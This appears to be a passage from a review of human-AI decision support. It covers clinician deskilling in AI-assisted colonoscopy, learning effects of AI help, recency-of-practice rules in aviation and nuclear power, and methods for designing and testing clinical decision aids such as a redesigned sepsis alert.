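*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

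| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The adjusted fall in Poland was 31%, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. But the AI had not improved these doctors' results, and they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

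Both findings could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after AI use stops. That would be only partly reassuring, because a hospital whose software suddenly fails is closer to the Polish situation, with staff who were using the AI the day before.

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed the results for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations and found no decline in detection rates in those done without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates seemed to improve. The study covered one centre and included no beginners, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software.

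The detection rate may also fail to measure part of a doctor's skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths. The hospital did not randomise patients, so the groups may have differed. Still, a clinic that tracked only the overall detection rate would not notice such a problem.

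### Learning with an AI

Most experiments on never-skilling come from outside medicine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, participants worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some of them with GPT-5, and then tried three more without help. Those who had used the AI got 71% of the last three right, while the others got 77%.

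The result depended on how people used the AI. Participants who mostly asked for answers got 65% right at the end, while those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76%. The groups had started at a similar level, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so a drop after 15 minutes probably reflects reduced effort more than a failure to learn.

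Studies of longer tasks found similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' practice in mathematics but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version that guided students largely avoided this harm. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those who had AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

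Some evidence from medicine points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. The kind of help may also matter. Software that marks a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, while a chatbot that supplies the answer may leave the trainee nothing to practise.

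None of these experiments tested mis-skilling. Greengrass proposes testing it by exposing clinicians to a known AI error, then checking whether they repeat the error later on a similar case without the AI.

### Scheduled practice

Gan and Gan recount that aviation and nuclear power already require recent practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning.

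Requiring a minimum number of hours or landings can protect the wrong skill. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. Three landings give pilots more practice in handling the aircraft than in diagnosing problems. The reactor rules come closer to what is needed because operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year.

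### BRACE

Greengrass also wants to protect skill during ordinary work. Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement (BRACE) is a proposed framework for diagnostic decision aids.

Within a case, the software prompts the clinician to reason before it shows its own answer. In Greengrass's invented example, a 58-year-old comes to an emergency department with chest pain after a long flight. The clinician records some possible causes, the findings that would tell them apart, and how confident they are. The software then shows its own list and marks where it is uncertain. It also records which diagnoses the clinician has set aside but not ruled out. When the patient returns 38 hours later, a different clinician sees that pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, was not ruled out, examines the patient for it and finds it.

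Clinicians can decline the invitation, and the software must show everything immediately if waiting could endanger the patient. That exception would often apply in suspected sepsis, so BRACE would do little to preserve skill during the case itself. Answering first also does not guarantee effort, as the kidney trial suggested.

The software may adjust how and when it helps from one case to the next. If a clinician repeatedly overlooks the same alternative diagnoses in patients with chest pain, the software can prompt the clinician to consider them in the next such case, but it must not change the evidence or its assessment. It can also offer a private review of an old case, followed by a similar one to solve without AI.

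BRACE limits what the software may infer about the clinician. It may record that nobody considered pericarditis, but not conclude that the clinician is careless, tired or incompetent. It may not compare clinicians, assume that a pattern in a clinician's chest pain cases holds in unrelated ones, or pass individual records to managers. Greengrass argues that without these limits, clinicians would hide the doubts that the software needs to see. The argument is persuasive, though Greengrass concedes that hospitals may not manage to keep the records separate. The limits also mean that a hospital could not use these records to find out which staff could cope in an outage.

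To measure their skill, clinicians solve a set of cases without the AI at the start and a comparable set later, then compare their two results. These tests are optional, so the clinicians whose skills have declined most may be the ones who avoid them.

BRACE is a proposal, and nobody has tested its central hypothesis that the amount and type of reasoning clinicians do during AI-supported cases predicts how well they later perform without AI. A fair test would have to account for case difficulty, since clinicians get more help on hard cases and also make more errors on them. BRACE also excludes purely perceptual tasks, so the colonoscopy studies are weak evidence for or against it. Its prompts and reviews would take time from busy staff, and only trials can establish whether the benefit is worth that time.

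### Which skills can lapse

Some skills may not be worth keeping. No clinician could do SepsisLab's calculations by hand, and there is no reason to teach them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that pooled research suggests earlier technologies did not cause a lasting loss of ability.

Practising without AI can harm patients, too. Among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, polyp detection was about eight percentage points higher with the AI. If the AI caused the whole difference, these doctors would miss polyps in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they performed without it. Practising on simulators and stored cases avoids this harm.

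A skill can lapse safely only if the AI is available whenever the decision arises or the decision can wait. Reading a mammogram can usually wait a day if the software is down, but treating a septic patient can't. Bainbridge applied similar reasoning to industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will help. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

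Letting a skill lapse safely requires more than an AI that is always available, because the AI can still be wrong. Something other than that skill has to catch its errors, such as a laboratory test or a second system with different weaknesses. The person's expertise must also add little while the AI is working, and other skills must not depend on the one that lapses. A doctor who can no longer recognise sepsis, for example, may also struggle to judge whether the treatment is working. A hospital that lets this skill lapse can't then name that doctor as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

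Not everyone has to keep a skill, provided that enough people do. Suppose a group loses a share $\delta$ of its skill in each period, and new training first counts in period $L$ after a failure. To stay above a minimum $K_{\min}$ until then, the group must start with

$$K_0 = \frac{K_{\min}}{(1-\delta)^{L-1}}$$

In Gan and Gan's example, the group loses 10% of its skill per period and training takes four periods, so at the time the AI fails it needs about 37% more skill than the minimum. Retraining is too slow to help a patient who develops sepsis during an outage, so every shift would need enough clinicians who can recognise sepsis without the AI.

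## Designing and testing a decision aid for professional use

To learn which skills its staff need to keep, a hospital has to study how they make the decision now, rather than study the software. This also shows where decisions go wrong and whether software could help. Designers who treat the person and the AI as one system start with this study. They then choose which stage of the decision to support and how the person and the AI will share it, and they test the two together.

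Many teams start with a model that predicts something well and then look for people to use it. As a result, a hospital can end up with a sepsis alert that arrives after clinicians have already diagnosed sepsis.

### Finding out how experts decide

**Cognitive task analysis** is a set of methods, mainly structured interviews and observation, for finding out what people notice and think about during a task. Experts find this hard to describe in general terms. For example, a doctor asked how to recognise sepsis will probably recite the textbook signs.

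In one common technique, the Critical Decision Method, the interviewer avoids this by asking about a single difficult case. The expert tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then goes back over each decision and asks what the expert noticed, what was uncertain, and what a less experienced colleague might have missed.

*Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system* (Assadi, Laussen and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers use the answers to list the decisions that people find hard, work out what each one requires, and sketch displays that would provide it. A US Navy research programme on decisions under stress was the first to use this approach.

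People can't report in interviews what they never noticed, so designers should compare the interviews with records of what happened.

### Police emergency calls

When someone in Britain dials 999 for the police, a call handler questions the caller, categorises the incident, checks police records and grades the urgency. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) interviewed four experienced handlers from West Midlands Police for *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*. They looked for "pain points", where mental effort adds little to the decision, and "value points", where it improves the decision.

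The handlers said they usually recognised an emergency within the first minute, sometimes just from shouting in the background, so they needed AI for this less than it had first appeared. Finding the caller was a bigger problem because, when a phone's location data were poor, handlers had to search several systems by hand while trying to support a frightened person. The search takes effort but little judgement, so Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon recommend automating it and letting the handler review the result.

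Choosing a category involved both kinds of effort. There are so many categories that, according to one handler, half the room would not remember the one for unlawful encampments. A handler also has to realise that an assault by a brother probably counts as domestic abuse. Software could show the likely categories and leave the choice to the handler.

The study is small, and nobody has built the tools it recommends. The finding about emergencies also needs checking, because handlers remember the emergencies they recognised better than those they missed. The police could check it by comparing the grades handlers gave with what officers found on arrival. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon still think AI could help with less obvious emergencies, and expect new handlers to benefit more than experienced ones.

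### Children with heart defects

A child born with a heart defect can deteriorate quickly from an ordinary infection, and the nearest emergency department may rarely see such children. Standard treatment can be dangerous for them. Extra fluid, for example, helps many sick children but can worsen heart failure in a child whose heart pumps weakly. Assadi and colleagues cite a survey of Michigan emergency physicians in which 52% of the general emergency physicians were unsure what oxygen level to expect in a child with a single pumping chamber, and another 18% gave a wrong answer.

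Assadi and colleagues analysed interviews with six heart specialists and seven emergency physicians. The emergency physicians worried most about choosing a treatment, but their difficulty began earlier, with understanding the child's heart. Specialists first pictured how blood flowed through that particular child's heart, then worked out the likely causes and treatments. Emergency physicians struggled to form this picture from reports full of acronyms, and some searched Google for a generic image. They also lost time looking for the child's normal vital signs. Software that only recommended a treatment might not have addressed these problems.

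The resulting prototype, MyHeartPass, shows a diagram of the child's own heart, past operations and normal vital signs. It lists heart-related causes to consider, how to check for each, and treatments that suit the child's circulation, and it provides a way to reach a specialist. It makes recommendations, but the physician can compare them with the diagram.

The emergency physicians in the study worked at a major children's heart centre, but the tool is also meant for community hospitals, where doctors may know less and need a simpler display. When Assadi and colleagues published the design, they were still testing its effect on treatment decisions in simulated cases.

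### Heart-lung machines

During heart surgery, a perfusionist runs the machine that takes over from the patient's heart and lungs. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists to design a decision aid, using interviews and prototypes instead of a formal cognitive task analysis.

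The perfusionists blamed fatigue for most surgical errors. They spent hours scanning monitors and answering alarms, and noise and crowding made it hard to follow what the rest of the team was doing. The designers therefore added a live feed of events from surgery, anaesthesia, nursing and perfusion. They placed it beside the vital-signs monitor, where perfusionists already look, and let users filter it by team.

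Perfusionists also said they would not always have time to respond to advice, so they wanted to be able to ignore it. They saw three kinds of explanation and preferred a decision tree to a table of probabilities or a description of when another action would be right. One said the tree helped users construct their own decisions. The designers kept the tree and coloured the path that led to the recommendation.

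In the final test, five perfusionists completed 84% of their assigned tasks without help, so they could mostly find their way around the screen. The test doesn't show that they would make better decisions, because experts on the research team had written the "AI" advice and none of it was deliberately wrong. Seelam and colleagues also point out that the event feed and reminders would not need AI, which a project that started with a model might never have discovered.

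### Choosing the stage and the form of sharing

These projects placed their support at different stages, depending on where the difficulties arose. The designer still has to decide what the person will do once the software is in place.

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, argue that the human's role must be designed before the interface, because a good interface cannot make an impossible job doable. They imagine a heating company that wants AI to help prepare quotations. The AI could read old project files and write the requirements for a new system, and an engineer would check them. But an engineer who no longer reads the files will gradually lose the knowledge needed to check the requirements.

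Zinsli and colleagues rate each proposed role by how often it uses the necessary knowledge and how much the person can learn from it. In their final design, the engineer still analyses the project, and the AI gives arguments for and against the engineer's ideas for the system. This protects the engineer's skill, but the company loses much of the time saving it hoped for. By the same criteria, automating a call handler's location search would be acceptable.

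The designer also needs to know who has which information. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing which data both parties have, which only one has, and which neither has. Greengrass lists information that clinical software may lack, including examination findings, the patient's circumstances and input from colleagues. HIV clinicians described social circumstances as central to their own assessment of a patient's risk (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*).

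People can sometimes contribute most by guiding which data the machine gathers. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) describes an experiment by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Chemists alone were right about 66% of the time, and the machine alone about 72%. When the chemists used their intuition to guide the machine's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76%.

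Finally, the designer decides how forcefully the software should intervene. Jalaeian and colleagues describe a range from displaying information, through recommending and interrupting, to taking control. They advise using the least force that will work, since forceful advice does more damage when it is wrong. They count any software that filters or infers as at least moderately forceful, so even an unobtrusive ranked list affects what people do.

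### Redesigning the sepsis alert

The clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted help choosing tests, not a late diagnosis. A better aid would therefore start helping when a patient arrives with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion, before anyone has settled on a cause.

The table compares a bare risk score with a possible redesign that builds on SepsisLab. The times are guesses that a hospital would need to check.

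| | Bare risk score | Redesigned aid | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "62%" | "35% to 80%", with a list of missing data | 10 seconds |
| Explanations | Sepsis only | The clinician's list, plus any serious cause it omits | 20 seconds |
| Next step | None | The one or two checks that best separate the explanations | 10 seconds, plus the check |
| Disagreement | A written reason for dismissing the alert | One tap to agree or disagree, with an optional reason | 5 seconds |
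| Interruption | Whenever the score crosses a threshold | Only when the patient is getting worse and nobody has recorded a plan | Usually none |

The additions take 45 seconds per patient, or more than 22 minutes over a shift of 30 patients, which is too much for a busy department. Opening the full display only for the six patients who might have an infection reduces this to four and a half minutes, not counting the checks.

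**Missing data.** A score of 62% based on a full set of results deserves more confidence than one based on a pulse and a temperature. If the display shows which data are missing, as American regulators already expect of some software, the clinician can get them. But if it also shows the score's uncertainty as a range, a busy clinician may find a wide range useless. A narrow range can also mislead, because SepsisLab's calculation covers only the uncertainty from tests it identifies as missing. The display should therefore list things the software never receives, such as how the patient looks and what the family has said.

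The clinician enters one or two possible causes of the patient's symptoms before the software adds its own, because an early suggestion can narrow what people consider. As in BRACE, each cause stays on the list for the next doctor to see until someone records evidence against it. But a long list encourages unnecessary tests, and even a short one can make people stop looking for other causes. The software could limit the list to four causes and always leave a blank line for another.

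Suppose that among 100 patients like this one, 50 have sepsis, 30 have a drug reaction and 20 have a viral infection. These figures are invented. For the next check, the clinician could order a blood test for inflammation or phone the pharmacy to ask whether the patient recently collected a drug that can cause fever.

| Result | Sepsis | Drug reaction | Viral infection | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
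| Inflammation raised | 45 | 15 | 10 | Sepsis | 45 |
| Inflammation normal | 5 | 15 | 10 | Drug reaction | 15 |
| Drug collected | 5 | 27 | 2 | Drug reaction | 27 |
| Drug not collected | 45 | 3 | 18 | Sepsis | 45 |

Without either check, the best guess is sepsis, which is right for 50 patients. The blood test raises the number of correct diagnoses to 60, and the phone call raises it to 72. SepsisLab would never suggest the call because it ranks only laboratory tests.

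The ranking also needs a time limit, so that checks that can affect the next decision come first. A blood culture may be the most informative test, but it is far too slow to top the list. The clinician should still take one to guide later treatment. None of this should delay antibiotics for a patient who is getting worse. Five of the 34 patients who had collected the drug still had sepsis.

The hospital can review clinicians' disagreements with the aid only if it records them. Clinicians record agreement or disagreement with a single tap, so overriding the aid takes no more work than accepting it. They can add a reason, such as "examination finding", which shows what information the software lacks. Clinicians may still fear that the record will be used against them. The hospital can keep it from managers but can't promise that a court will never see it.

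The aid stops sending alerts once someone has ordered treatment, which removes the alerts that the clinicians in Zhang's study found most pointless. If a patient is deteriorating and has no recorded plan, the aid interrupts and immediately shows its full assessment, without first asking for the clinician's ideas. It will sometimes interrupt a doctor who has a plan but hasn't had time to write it down.

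### Testing the pair

The redesign relies on guesses about how clinicians will behave, some of which are probably wrong. Rayo, Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University have developed **joint activity testing** to check such guesses. They measure how people perform with a tool on cases where it is right, mediocre or badly wrong, and report the results for each kind of case separately.

In their largest test in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who had an emergency and low for those who did not.

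Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. They then made mistakes even on cases that nurses without AI found easy. Adding the highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed whatever effect the highlighted data had.

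Most participants were students, and they gave ratings instead of treating patients, so these percentages are not estimates of missed emergencies. The result is still a warning for the sepsis redesign, because if clinicians disregard the information around a prominent number, showing missing data and rival explanations beside it may achieve little. A hospital should also test a version that hides the risk estimate until the clinician asks for it.

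An average can hide serious harm, so it is important to report clinicians' accuracy separately for the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. It raises clinicians' accuracy from 80% to 90% on those cases but lowers it from 70% to 30% on the other ten. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 84%, even though clinicians now get seven of those ten cases wrong instead of three.

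A test of the sepsis aid would need at least four kinds of case:

- an ordinary infection that the software recognises
- a drug reaction that it mistakes for sepsis
- a septic patient without a fever, whom it rates as low risk
- a patient unlike those in its training data, such as a recent transplant recipient

Different clinicians would work through these cases unaided, with the bare score, and with each version of the redesign. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends comparing physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, and measuring their accuracy, speed and confidence and how well the tool fits their work. That comparison would not show whether people using the aid do worse than the software alone, so the researchers should also record how the software does without them.

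Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend measuring workload and recovery from error. To measure workload, researchers could give participants other patients to look after and count the tasks they delay. To measure recovery, they could record how often and how quickly clinicians notice a mistake. Two aids might mislead clinicians equally often at first, but if users of one notice the mistake within 20 minutes and users of the other take three hours, the first is much safer.

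Users' own reports are a poor measure of whether a tool helps them. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the AI research nonprofit METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Morey and colleagues admit that joint activity testing is slow and expensive and takes expertise. They also warn that fixing every fault found in a test will not make a system safe, since no test finds every fault. It is more useful to learn whether people can recover from a fault that nobody expected. One way to test this is to have outsiders write a few of the test cases and keep them secret from the designers.

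Simulated cases can't show how an aid fits into a real shift, so the hospital also has to study it in use. Few researchers do this. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* identified thirteen reports on AI that can plan and carry out tasks, only two of which evaluated it in nurses' live work. The reviewers found no study of how anyone handled accountability or redress after an AI error.

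### What acute-care clinicians say

Surveys are better for finding out why clinicians might refuse to use an aid. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11.

Three-quarters of those surveyed would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. All of them considered transparency important, and 91% considered it highly important that AI not disrupt their work. One nurse said that people would avoid a tool that made them click more, which is a real objection to the sepsis redesign. More respondents also wanted help choosing antibiotics (41) than sepsis prediction (28).

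Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them opt in to its suggestion. This design suits advice about a problem the clinician already suspects. But a clinician who doesn't suspect sepsis has little reason to ask for help with it, and Penda's clinicians in Nairobi often skipped feedback they had to click to see. A quiet display that rarely interrupts seems a better compromise.

Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. But hiding the source would be a mistake, since clinicians need to know where advice comes from to judge it. The alert could put the medical reason first and name the model underneath.

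Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI for less sick patients first, where trust is highest. That would give staff practice at low risk, but it could also give them false confidence, because software that does well on simple cases may fail on complicated ones. The survey is also limited because only 22 respondents had used AI in their clinical work, the alerts were mock-ups, and several of the researchers were involved in a trial of a similar alert.

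### Matching the form of sharing to the work

When a decision must be made before a person can understand the problem, asking for approval adds nothing, so people have to set the machine's limits beforehand. When there is a little more time, it matters whether someone can undo the action. Software can search for a caller's address without permission because a handler can discard a wrong result, but giving antibiotics should require approval because nobody can take back a dose.

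How information is divided between the human and the AI matters most when there is time to use it. If each has information the other lacks, both should contribute while the decision is being made. If both rely on the same image or record, dividing the cases between them may work better than having them assess each case together.

The table suggests which form of decision aid to try first for each kind of work. The evidence is strongest for mammography, where there has been a large randomised trial, and weakest for work where people have only seconds to decide.

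| Time available | Can someone undo the action? | Who has the information | Form to try first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Often not | Mostly the machine | Supervisory control, with limits set in advance | Protecting an overloaded power line |
| Minutes | Yes | Mostly the machine | Supervisory control, with results open to review | Locating an emergency caller |
| Minutes to hours | Not fully | Each has some the other lacks | Shared control, with help choosing the next check | Suspected sepsis |
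| Minutes to hours | Until the patient leaves | The person, who has written down a plan | Critiquing aid | Prescribing in a clinic |
| Hours | Until treatment starts | Both have the same record, and the AI is more accurate | Recommendation aid | Diagnosing a rare disease |
| Days | Yes, with another reading | Both have the same image | Traded control, with checks on the cases each handles | Screening mammograms |
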